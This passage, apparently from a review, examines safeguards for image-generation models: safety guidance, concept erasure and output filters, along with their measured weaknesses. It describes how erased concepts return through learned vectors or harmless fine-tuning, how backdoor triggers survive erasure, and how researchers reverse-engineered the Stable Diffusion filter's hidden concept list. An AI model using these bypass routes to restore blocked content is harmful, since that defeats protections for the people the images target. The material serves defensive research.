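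Lexica's search uses CLIP to match the keyword to the image and ignores the wording of the prompt. Many prompts in the set therefore look harmless. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and its ratings correlated only weakly with how often a prompt produced an inappropriate image. A list of forbidden words would miss most of these prompts.

The researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. The first, Q16, was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to moral. Those photographs contained little nudity, so the researchers added a second classifier, NudeNet, and counted only its detections of exposed genitals.

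| Setting | Warm-up δ | Scale s | Threshold λ | Momentum m | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.8 |

The maximum setting cut the rate by more than three quarters, and the true reduction may be larger because Q16 wrongly flags many harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that its false alarm rate is roughly the rate they measured for the maximum setting. If the classifiers flagged 9% of harmless images and caught every harmful one, the true rates would be about 33% without guidance and 4% with the strong setting. This calculation also assumes that the maximum setting leaves no harmful images.

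An average over prompts also hides the worst cases. The researchers estimated that if a user tried 25 of these prompts, 96% of the images from the worst prompt would be inappropriate without guidance, 72% with the strong setting, and 60% with the maximum. False alarms inflate these figures more than they inflate the averages.

A simpler alternative is negative prompting, which many users already know. It replaces ε_0 with ε_u in the ordinary guidance formula, giving ε_u + g(ε_p − ε_u). With negative prompting, 18% of images were still inappropriate. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that their method works better, but only its two stronger settings did, and the medium one performed about equally well. The maximum setting closely resembles negative prompting. Its threshold is so high that μ is 1 almost everywhere, and without momentum the formula reduces to ε_0 + g(ε_p − ε_u), which differs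 from negative prompting only in the first term.

### Effects on image quality

FID rose from 14.4 to 18.8 as guidance got stronger, so the generated images moved further from real photographs. The match between image and prompt, measured with CLIP, barely changed.

In a user study on a separate set of prompts, people compared guided images with the originals. At the strong setting, they judged the guided image better or equally good 63% of the time and favoured the original 37% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues take this as a slight preference for guided images, but the 63% includes people who had no preference, so it doesn't show that by itself. According to the appendix, preferences shifted towards guided images at stronger settings, perhaps because the pictures became more cheerful.

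According to the Hugging Face page on SAGE, a safety method that fine-tunes the text encoder, FID and CLIP scores can hide damage. Earlier safety methods seem harmless by these usual measures, but in tests by SAGE's developers, one of them lowered the score on TIFA, a finer test of whether an image contains what its prompt describes, by 6.2%. SAGE lowered it by 1.2%. These comparisons concern fine-tuning, but much of the evidence that safety guidance preserves quality also comes from FID and CLIP scores.

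### Later methods

The I2P results date from 2022 and come from a model that developers have since replaced. Friedrich and colleagues found that newer open models generate more unsafe images than older ones, so neither the 39% nor the 9% is a good guide to current models. SAGE is a newer method, but its published example still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, so its average attack success rate of 1.2% is also weak evidence about current models.

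Some later methods act on the prompt instead of the noise prediction. Zhang, He and Chen (2024), in *SteerDiff*, trained a small network to scan the prompt's vectors for unsafe words and phrases. When it finds one with vector e, the program replaces the vector with

e′ = a W e + (1 − a) e,

where a sets the strength of the change. To learn the matrix W, the researchers collected unsafe phrases and had a language model write a safe counterpart for each, such as "saved" for "killed". They then chose W to minimise ‖e_safe − W e_unsafe‖² over these pairs.

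Prompts without unsafe phrases pass through unchanged, which should protect harmless images better than a correction at every step. But SteerDiff depends on recognising harm in the text, and harmless-looking I2P prompts often lead to harmful images. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that one matrix handles all kinds of harm, so an operator can't reduce violence while still allowing nudity. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) also targets the prompt, but rewrites it.

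Other methods also intervene during generation but try to limit side effects. One uses a few labelled images to learn where an unsafe concept appears in the cross-attention maps, then corrects that part of the picture strongly and the area around it more weakly. *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (2024) uses two latents to preserve the scene's context, without editing the model.

### What the model already has to know

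Safety guidance relies on what the model has learned about the images that unsafe text describes. If a model had never learned what nudity looks like, the word "nudity" would hardly change its prediction. The difference ε_u − ε_0 would then contain little information about nudity, so the correction would have little effect on it. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data, which conflicts with the argument for censoring that data.

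They also tested guidance on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer had filtered sexual images from the training data. The table shows the share of inappropriate images with no guidance and at the maximum setting.

| Category | Version 1.4, none | Version 1.4, maximum | Version 2.0, none | Version 2.0, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 35% | 6% | 29% | 5% |
| Hate | 40% | 9% | 44% | 15% |
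| Harassment | 34% | 9% | 40% | 14% |
| Violence | 43% | 14% | 44% | 14% |
| All seven categories | 39% | 9% | 40% | 10% |

Filtering did not noticeably weaken guidance against sexual content, and combining the two gave the lowest rate of such content. Guidance worked less well against hate and harassment in version 2.0, but the filter had not targeted those categories. That version also used a different text encoder, which may explain the drop.

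This is only a mild test of the conflict. The classifiers still flagged 29% of the images that the filtered model generated from the sexual prompts, so the model had evidently learned a good deal about such content, and its text encoder had been trained on unfiltered data. A stricter filter might make guidance less effective, because the model would have learned less about the content it was being steered away from. That would matter little as long as the model couldn't generate the content, but it would matter more if someone later fine-tuned the model on harmful pictures with captions that contain none of the 20 terms, since the model might then generate the content without connecting it to the unsafe text.

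### What the text leaves out, and what it changes by mistake

The 20 terms cover many kinds of visible harm but not harm that depends on facts outside the picture. For example, a fake photograph of a politician at a meeting that never took place may show no violence, nudity or anything else on the list. The effect of abstract terms such as "hate" also depends on which pictures the model has learned to associate with them. Schramowski and colleagues warn that these associations may reflect the attitudes of the groups most represented in the training data.

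Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* shows how an operator can view and edit the list. But the text encoder accepts a limited number of tokens, and the code from MindSpore Lab cuts off anything beyond that. Adding terms may also weaken the effect of each one, since the program turns the whole list into a single prediction.

The text can also suppress legitimate content because it includes "blood" and "weapons", which belong in many medical and historical pictures. Stronger settings remove more of it. In Schramowski and colleagues' examples, the weak setting removed splashes of blood but not severe injuries, and it could leave nudity in oil paintings. The medium setting put a nude figure in something like a bikini, and the strong setting put it in a dress.

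Schramowski and colleagues point out that an adult artist and a young child need different steering strengths. For children, they suggest combining the maximum setting with a safety filter. That setting has no warm-up, so it changes the picture before its composition has formed and may produce a very different image.

### Why guidance may miss planted harm

Schramowski and colleagues tested models that had learned harmful content from web data, not deliberately poisoned models, so what follows is an inference from the formula and their results.

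Guidance may work fairly well if the planted image shows something that the unsafe text describes, such as nudity or blood. All three predictions start from the same half-finished image, so ε_u can respond to nudity taking shape there even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In an experiment that supports this, researchers generated images for 50 countries from short prompts that did not ask for nudity. Over 75% of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%, because the training data contained so much pornography associated with the word. The strong setting reduced the rate to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average. Guidance can therefore counteract a harmful association with an ordinary word, although it did not remove the bias entirely. The countries with the most nudity before guidance still tended to have the most afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52).

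A hateful meme that an attacker has linked to the word "cat" is harder to block. Let d be the change in the noise prediction that turns a cat into the meme. The correction opposes this change only to the extent that the dot product γ · d is positive. γ mostly follows ε_u − ε_0, the direction of whatever the model draws for the unsafe text. If training has not linked the meme to words such as "hate", that direction may be nearly perpendicular to d. Guidance would then steer the image away from blood and weapons but leave the meme in place.

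In a crudely poisoned model, the spread of the meme to other prompts might accidentally help suppress it. If the unsafe text also produced parts of the meme, ε_u would contain some of d, and guidance would push against d. The stealthier attack by Wu and colleagues reduced that spread, so it would probably weaken this protection too.

The attacker captioned the meme as a cat, so naming the meme in the safety text would help only if the model also associated it with its real name. An operator who put "cat" in the safety text might suppress the meme, but could no longer expect the model to draw cats.

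A symbol that appears without any cue in the prompt should be even harder to remove. In the logo attack by Jang and colleagues, the captions never mentioned the logo, so the model learned to add it whatever the prompt. The logo would then affect ε_0 and ε_u about equally and largely cancel out of their difference, so guidance would subtract almost none of it.

### Who controls the setting

Safety guidance is part of the software that runs the model, so whoever runs the software can turn it off. In MindSpore Lab's code, setting the safety scale to 1 or less disables it, and the program only prints a warning. According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the output records which safety text the program applied, or "None" if guidance was off. This record helps honest operators keep track, but it doesn't stop others from turning guidance off. The method also requires classifier-free guidance,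 so the code skips safety guidance if the user turns classifier-free guidance off.

Some operators seem to want fewer restrictions. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica's own image generator produced pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety filter would have blocked. They warn that others could misuse guidance to produce more harmful images or to censor a model without telling its users. They urge operators to disclose what they suppress.

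A company that keeps the model on its own servers can prevent users from changing the safety guidance setting, although prompts written to get around safeguards still weaken the protection. With open weights, a user can run the model in software that has no safety guidance.

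## Erasing harmful concepts from a trained model

Users of an open model can switch safety guidance off, so researchers have tried to build a similar change into the weights. Concept erasure alters a trained model so that it no longer draws a named concept. This takes far less computation than training a new model on filtered data. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, whereas their method takes 1,000 short training steps. They also claimed that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights, but later studies give good reasons to doubt this.

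### Training a model to avoid a concept

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name, such as "nudity", and no pictures. It freezes the original model and fine-tunes a copy. At each training step, the copy generates a half-finished image for the name. The frozen model predicts the noise in that image twice, with and without the name, and the program combines the two predictions into a target that points away from the concept. The copy then learns to predict this target whenever it receives the name:

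L = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − (ε_0 − η(ε_c − ε_0))‖² ]

- c is the concept's name, and z_t is the half-finished image at time step t.
- ε_θ is the prediction of the copy in training.
- ε_0 and ε_c are the frozen model's predictions without text and with the name.
- η sets the strength of the erasure.

The target is the ordinary guidance formula with a scale of −η. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the original model predicts 0.10 without text and 0.16 for "nudity". With η = 1, the copy learns to predict 0.04 for "nudity" instead. If a user types "nudity" at a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's combined prediction is 0.55 and the copy's is −0.35, assuming the copy still predicts 0.10 without text.

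The effect of erasing a concept depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, so it acts mainly when a prompt names the concept. Erasing Van Gogh's style this way left other painters' styles almost unchanged. ESD-u trains the denoiser's other layers, which help produce a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that produce it don't ask for it.

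Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a later method from Gandikota's group, computes new cross-attention matrices directly, without any training steps. The new matrices give a celebrity's name, for example, the same effect as "a person", while a list of other words keeps its old effect. EvilEdit uses much the same calculation to plant a backdoor. Other methods fine-tune the text encoder. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a developer can then reuse the altered encoder in other models that use the same encoder.

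### Early results and newer methods

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-u on the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and erasing "nudity" reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417. The erasure also improved Stable Diffusion 1.4's FID slightly, from 14.5 to 13.7, perhaps because the photographs used for comparison contain no nudity.

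Stronger erasure did more damage to other content. When the erasure strength η was raised from 1 to 10, the share of nudity that ESD-u removed rose from 83% to 92%, but the drop in a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. Objects were also harder to erase cleanly. After "church" was erased, 54% of the pictures generated for that word still showed a recognisable church, since the model sometimes left out only the crosses.

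Newer methods remove more. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe et al., 2025) compared six methods from 2023 and 2024 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the 931 sexual prompts from I2P. A detector counted 197 exposed body parts after ESD, 83 after UCE, 52 after RECE, 45 after MACE, 34 after Receler and 18 after AdvUnlearn. The paper also describes two more recent methods that it did not include in the comparison. *EraseFlow* (2025) shifts probability between whole denoising paths instead of correcting single predictions, and GEM (2026), from Braun's group, is designed for newer models such as FLUX.

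These newer models may need such methods. On FLUX, the detector counted 275 exposed body parts after ESD and 245 after UCE, more than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Braun and colleagues did not report the count for FLUX before erasure, so part of the difference may come from the model.

Developers can also erase hundreds of concepts at once with MACE or a method called SPEED, according to *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025). But concepts overlap inside the network, and *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating each one as if developers could suppress it in isolation. *CoreUnlearn* (2026) adds that erasing a concept tends to damage other content more when the replacement is very different from what the model drew before.

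### Whether the concept is gone

A model that no longer draws a dog for "dog" may have lost the ability, or it may only avoid dogs when it receives that word. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call these removal and avoidance, and they designed several tests to tell them apart:

- **Learned vector.** A program searches for a word vector that makes the erased model draw the concept.
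- **Unfinished image.** The original model carries out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model completes the picture.
- **Extra noise.** The program adds noise after each step, so that generation can take paths it would normally miss, and keeps the best of several attempts.

They applied these tests to ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides ESD, UCE and RECE, they tested gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, and Task Vector, which first strengthens the concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains against them. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, other concepts.

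| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned vector | Unfinished image | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% | 22% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 55% | 31% | 71% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 45% | 13% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
| Task Vector | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

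All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts. But after UCE or ESD-x, a single new word vector brought the concept back in at least about two thirds of the pictures. Finding that vector changed none of the model's weights, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to draw the concept. These two methods mainly disconnect the concept from its name. Adversarial prompts, which attackers find by automated search, can also recover erased content from many models.

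The model treated with gradient ascent resisted every test in the table, but it drew other concepts recognisably only about half the time. A model that draws badly in general will also draw the erased concept badly, so the figures probably overstate how selectively gradient ascent removed it.

The test with unfinished images also has a weakness, because after ten steps by the original model the picture may already contain much of the concept, and finishing it requires less knowledge than drawing it from nothing. In another test, the models filled in a missing part of a picture. Task Vector, which had resisted the learned vector, still restored a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The classifier scores for that test are not very informative, because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part the models had not filled in.

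None of these tests covered nudity, violence or hate. Lu and colleagues say abstract concepts such as violence were beyond the scope of their study. Such concepts may well be harder to remove because they have no single appearance or name.

### Harmless fine-tuning can bring a concept back

If the ability to draw an erased concept survives in the weights, later training may accidentally restore the model's use of it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested this with seven erasure methods in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on harmless pictures of the same general kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned it on 250 generated pictures of ten others.

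For unsafe content, they erased hate, harassment, violence and self-harm together. They then fine-tuned on pictures for I2P prompts that had never produced a flagged image in ten attempts, and tested the model on prompts that had produced one at least 70% of the time. The table shows how often a classifier recognised an erased celebrity or flagged a picture as unsafe.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after |
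|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 32% | 88% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% | 40% | 85% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| SDD | 56% | 97% | – | – |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 28% | 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 65% | 67% |

Harmless training had a large effect on the methods that rely on fine-tuning and undid some of them almost completely. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it raised the unsafe rate after ESD from 16% to 78%. The table gives no unsafe rates for SDD because erasing unsafe content left the model unable to draw anything. In a smaller test with ten celebrities, 20 training steps were enough to start reversing MACE.

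UCE was the most stable method, even when the later fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights. This stability is useful for erasing celebrities but matters little for unsafe content, because 65% of the pictures were still unsafe after erasure. UCE changes how the model responds to particular words, and a prompt can describe a violent scene without using any of them. MACE did best on unsafe content, with 32% of pictures flagged as unsafe after fine-tuning, though the classifier, Q16, also flags many harmless pictures.

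Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model sometimes generated an erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car for the prompt "airplane". They consider this especially worrying, but it happened for under 1% of prompts with every method. Their main finding is more serious in practice, because someone who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose has no reason to check whether erased content has returned.

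They attribute the return to overlap: training on new faces changes some of the same weights that the model used for the erased faces, so it can restore part of what erasure suppressed. Their proof covers only a simplified linear model. Its bound depends on the smallest overlap between the erased concept and any direction in the new training, and that minimum is zero if even one direction has no overlap. The proof therefore doesn't establish their stronger claim that any overlap is enough.

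Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) tries to prepare the model in advance, so that later training does not bring the concept back.
- *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) stores the safety changes in a separate LoRA file. The user detaches the file before fine-tuning and attaches it again afterwards.
- *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the weight changes most likely to restore the concept and restricts them during later fine-tuning.

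The last two work only if whoever fine-tunes the model cooperates, so they could keep honest users from restoring the erased content by accident but would not stop anyone who wants it back. Restricting weight changes may also make it harder to teach the model new things that resemble the erased concept. *Projected Gradient Unlearning* notes that researchers still seldom test whether safety methods survive harmless fine-tuning, although *SPQR* (2025) now offers a benchmark for this.

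### A backdoor that survives erasure

Braun and colleagues studied how an attacker could make a concept survive erasure. The attacker links a secret trigger to something that a developer is likely to erase later, such as nudity or a particular person, and publishes the model. A developer who downloads the model and erases the concept by name finds that the name no longer produces it, but the trigger still may.

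They tested four versions of the attack. One used only mislabelled pictures, one altered the text encoder, and one edited the cross-attention matrices. The strongest, called the deep version, trained small changes throughout the denoiser. The table gives results for the deep version on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The celebrity and object columns show how often the trigger produced the erased concept. Chance would give about 10% for objects, because the classifier had ten classes. The last column shows how erasure without any attack affected pictures of other celebrities. It gives the share that a classifier still recognised, which was 92% before erasure.

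| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Body parts, no backdoor | Body parts, with trigger | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 82% | 94% | 83 | 897 | 91% |
| ESD | 55% | 71% | 197 | 820 | 84% |
| MACE | 49% | 74% | 45 | 315 | 91% |
| RECE | 80% | 94% | 52 | 819 | 71% |
| Receler | 19% | 35% | 34 | 131 | 67% |
| AdvUnlearn | 57% | 62% | 18 | 38 | 92% |

The backdoor survived every erasure method to some degree. When the model had been erased with RECE, the trigger raised the number of exposed body parts almost sixteenfold. Some of this increase may be new nudity rather than recovered nudity, because the attacker trained the trigger to produce nudity whatever else the prompt described.

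The trigger can survive because neither erasure formula contains it. ESD trains the model on the concept's name, and UCE changes the effect of the words on its list. The trigger has its own vector, so erasure affects it only through side effects on shared weights. Information about what the person or object looks like often remains in the model, and the trigger still activates it.

The weaker attacks support this explanation. One alters the text encoder so that the trigger gets nearly the same vector as the celebrity's name. An erasure method that changes how the denoiser treats that vector disables both, and against such methods the attack mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. AdvUnlearn instead changes the text encoder and leaves the denoiser alone, and against it the attack succeeded 44% of the time for celebrities and 83% for objects. Another attack puts a backdoor in the cross-attention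 matrices. It survived UCE, which edits those same matrices one word at a time, in 69% of pictures of celebrities and 92% of pictures of objects.

The attack that used only mislabelled pictures succeeded against RECE 80% of the time for celebrities, but almost never against AdvUnlearn. The poison made up 1% of the data during 100,000 steps of continued training, a share an outsider could hardly reach in a large web dataset.

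Newer models were vulnerable too. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the deep attack succeeded 71% to 91% of the time against the three erasure methods that worked there. On FLUX, it nearly tripled the number of exposed body parts after erasure.

A backdoor can also make erasure by name less effective. After one attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD left the erased celebrity recognisable in 56% of pictures, compared with 13% on the clean model. Braun and colleagues suggest that developers treat such failures as a possible sign of poisoning. They also tried the detector T2IShield, which ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than a clean one about 90% of the time. However, their trigger was a random string of letters, the kind of trigger such detectors handle best.

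### What robust training achieves and costs

Defenders have responded by searching, during erasure, for inputs that still produce the concept. When they find one, they change the model so that input no longer works, then search again. RECE makes these changes with direct edits like those of UCE. *Receler* (2023) adds small networks after the cross-attention layers and trains them with adversarial prompts and an ESD-style target. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder in a similar way and uses a selected set of ordinary prompts to protect other content.

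Independent tests only partly support the claims for these methods. RECE left little nudity in the clean model, but in tests by Lu and colleagues a learned vector restored the erased concept in 58% of pictures. The deep backdoor defeated RECE about as easily as it defeated UCE, probably because RECE's search finds inputs related to the concept and misses an arbitrary trigger. Receler resisted the deep backdoor best for celebrities and objects, but it reduced the share of other celebrities that a classifier recognised from 92% to 67%. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, STEREO resisted the learned vector but made the model draw many unrelated concepts badly.

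AdvUnlearn is the best compromise in these results for preventing nudity. It left the fewest exposed body parts, both with and without the deep backdoor, and did no measurable harm to pictures of other celebrities. It was less thorough with objects, which the classifier still recognised in 29% of pictures after erasure by name. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not test RECE, Receler or AdvUnlearn, so their study doesn't show whether the extra training in these methods also prevents a concept from returning after harmless fine-tuning.

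When an attacker has linked a hateful meme to "cat", neither the meme's real name nor "cat" is a suitable target for erasure by name or for safety guidance. Some newer methods train a model against unsafe pictures instead of words, which might avoid this problem if the training pictures include the meme. Braun and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor could survive these methods.

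## Filtering outputs, and what happens when the weights are public

Safety guidance and concept erasure both rely on naming the harmful concept, so neither deals well with a hateful meme that an attacker has linked to the word "cat". A safety filter doesn't depend on the prompt. It is a separate program that checks each finished image and blocks it if it detects forbidden content. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with such a filter in 2022, but its developers did not document how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed it from the public code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. Papers on poisoning often cite this study, although it is an audit of the filter and involved no poisoning.

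### How the Stable Diffusion filter works

The filter checks each picture in four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector v.
2. The program compares v with three "special care" vectors. If v is close enough to any of them, the program lowers the thresholds for the next steps.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between v and 17 other vectors, one for each forbidden concept.
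4. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept, the user gets a black image instead of the picture.

In symbols, the filter blocks the picture if

cos(v, c_i) > b_i − a for at least one i from 1 to 17.

Here c_i is the vector of the i-th forbidden concept and b_i is its usual threshold. The reduction a is zero for most pictures and positive for those near a special care vector. Suppose b_i is 0.20 and a picture scores 0.195. The picture normally passes, but if it is near a special care vector and a is 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.19 and the filter blocks it.

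CLIP places texts and images in the same space, so the developers did not have to collect forbidden pictures. They wrote a short text for each concept and computed the text's vector. They published the vectors and thresholds but not the texts, so reading the code did not reveal which concepts the filter blocked.

Rando and colleagues recovered the texts with a dictionary attack, which is also used to recover weak passwords. Working backwards from a vector to its text is hard, but anyone can compute the vector of a guessed word, because CLIP is public. They did this for long lists of likely words and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found almost perfect matches for the other two. They also recovered two of the three special care concepts exactly and found a close match for the third. After publishing, they learned that the list was available in plain text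 in a LAION repository that the filter's code did not mention, and the list confirmed that the attack had worked.

### What it blocked and what it missed

All 17 concepts concern nudity or sexual content, not violence. The researchers easily generated violent and gory pictures that the filter passed, including some of children. The three special care concepts all describe children, but they only make the 17 sexual checks stricter, so they do nothing about violent pictures without sexual content.

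This gap also explains why the filter missed nearly all the bloody images in the BadReward experiments.

The filter blocked many sexual images, as intended, but because it scores each image as a whole, it can miss a harmful part. Rando and colleagues suggest checking parts of each image separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although the pictures were not explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". With only 15 attempts, the true rate could be between about 30% and 75%, but the difference from the other prompts is clear. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts, presumably because of something in its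 training data.

An attacker can create such an association on purpose, as Carlini and colleagues did by poisoning CLIP's training data. A developer who builds a filter on CLIP therefore has to trust that data as well as the image generator's.

### Whether to publish the list

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers accepted this point but thought the disadvantages outweighed it. Someone who built an app on Stable Diffusion could not tell that the filter ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a second check. Hiding the concepts could also conceal censorship. Rando and colleagues make a similar criticism of OpenAI, which had described its filter for DALL·E without saying exactly which concepts it blocked.

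Their reply is convincing here. The developers could have put the list behind a content warning, which would have protected casual readers without hiding it from app builders. Secrecy might also be meant to hinder people trying to get around a filter, although the developers did not give this reason. It would have achieved little in this case, since anyone could run the filter on their own computer and test as many pictures as they liked.

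Rando and colleagues also recommend a public record of known failures, like those for ordinary software, and a contact for people who find new ones. This might have helped because outsiders had very little time to test the filter before the model became public. Stability AI made the model public 12 days after announcing a controlled release for researchers, and the developers added the filter only three days before the public release.

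### Pictures whose meaning depends on context

Hateful memes are harder to filter than nudity because their meaning depends on who uses them and against whom, as well as on what is visible in the picture. The Stable Diffusion filter passes Pepe the Frog because it checks only for sexual content. Wu and colleagues mention a broader classifier that was built to recognise sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. Its accuracy was over 90% on unsafe images in general but only 44.19% on hateful memes.

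A high average can easily hide such a weakness. Suppose that memes make up 5% of a test set and that the classifier is right about 93% of the other images. Its overall accuracy would be

0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 44.19% ≈ 90.6%.

A company that looked only at this total would think the classifier worked well, but it would work much worse for the people the memes insult.

Lowering the filter's threshold would catch more hateful memes but also block more harmless cartoons. The operator could instead compare each picture with a list of known hateful memes, much as child-protection organisations use lists of known abuse images. This should work for close copies of known memes, but less well for new ones.

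A poisoned model might also be detectable because its pictures don't match their prompts. To measure the strength of their attack, Wu and colleagues used the image-text model BLIP to test whether pictures generated for a word still showed the right thing. An image service could run the same test on every picture. If a user asked for a cat and got a hateful meme, the test could flag the mismatch without recognizing the meme as hateful. But models often draw ordinary prompts badly, so the test would raise false alarms. It would also miss small additions to an otherwise correct picture, such as the logos planted by Jang and colleagues, which hardly changed the CLIP similarity between prompt and image.

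### Checking the prompt as well as the picture

An operator can also check the prompt before the model generates an image. Rando and colleagues note that DALL·E already had such a filter in 2022. The image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in 2025 has checks on both the prompt and the finished picture. It predicts the picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text, instead of using diffusion, but this matters little for the checks because they examine only the generator's input and output.

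Two checks help most when the prompt describes the harm. Let m_p be the share of harmful requests that the prompt check misses and m_i the share of harmful pictures that the image check misses. If the two make independent mistakes, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

m_p × m_i.

If two checks each independently missed 10% of harmful requests, only 1% of those requests would succeed. These rates are only illustrative, and real checks may well miss the same unusual cases. Each check also adds false alarms, so if each wrongly blocked 2% of harmless requests, the two together would block about 4%.

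The prompt check hardly helps against harmful images planted by poisoning, because the prompt may be harmless. The share of hateful pictures that reaches the user is then close to m_i, which is 10% in this example. For hateful memes, m_i could be much higher.

Real filters can do far worse than the one in this example, and a low miss rate is little evidence of a good filter unless the false-block rate is also known. In the BadReward tests, Q16 caught most of the bloody images but also rejected most of the pictures it checked, which would make it useless for most services.

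A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least tighten its safeguards for everyone after a failure. Early in 2026, users could make the chatbot Grok sexualise pictures of women and children. According to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), the platform X then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also promised to block users from generating similar images in countries where they are illegal. The British regulator Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation into what had gone wrong.

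### What changes when anyone can download the model

With open weights, the developer loses this control. The Stable Diffusion filter runs after the model has generated the image, so a user can remove it without changing the model. The other safeguards are harder to remove, but a user with the weights can weaken or undo each of them.

| Safeguard | On a company's servers | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
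| Data censoring | Users can't retrain the model unless the company offers this | Users can fine-tune the model on the missing content |
| Safety guidance | The company chooses the setting | Users can turn it off |
| Concept erasure | Users can only search for prompts that get around it | Users can also restore the concept by further training |
| Safety filter | Every picture passes through it | Users can delete it |

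Restoring censored content takes much less work than training a new model. Restoring a whole category would take more than the handful of pictures used to plant a single meme, but only one person has to do it. That person can save the result as a LoRA, which others can load without any training. A LoRA may also contain a hidden function, as in the PoisonLoRA attack.

A developer can publish a safer version, as LAION did with its dataset, but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Censoring the training data has an advantage here because users have to supply the missing content themselves. Rando and colleagues expected it to prevent more misuse than any output filter.

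Open release also has safety benefits. Rando and colleagues could audit the filter because its code and vectors were public, and app builders who read the audit could add their own checks for violence. Most of the experiments on poisoning, guidance and erasure also needed a model whose weights the researchers could change. But the people who benefit from this openness are mostly not those harmed by the resulting images, so the benefits do not simply cancel the harm.

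### How much misuse there is

The most systematic recent figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its analysts check whether each AI-generated picture meets the legal definition of this material.

| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 13 |
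| 2025 | over 4,500 | 3,440 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | – |

The still-image figures come from The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), and the video figures come from the article in The Independent. Most of the images assessed in 2026 showed girls and children aged seven to 13, and some showed children under two (IWF, 2026). The 40% increase in the headline compares six months with all of 2025, so the analysts found almost three times as many images per month as in 2025.

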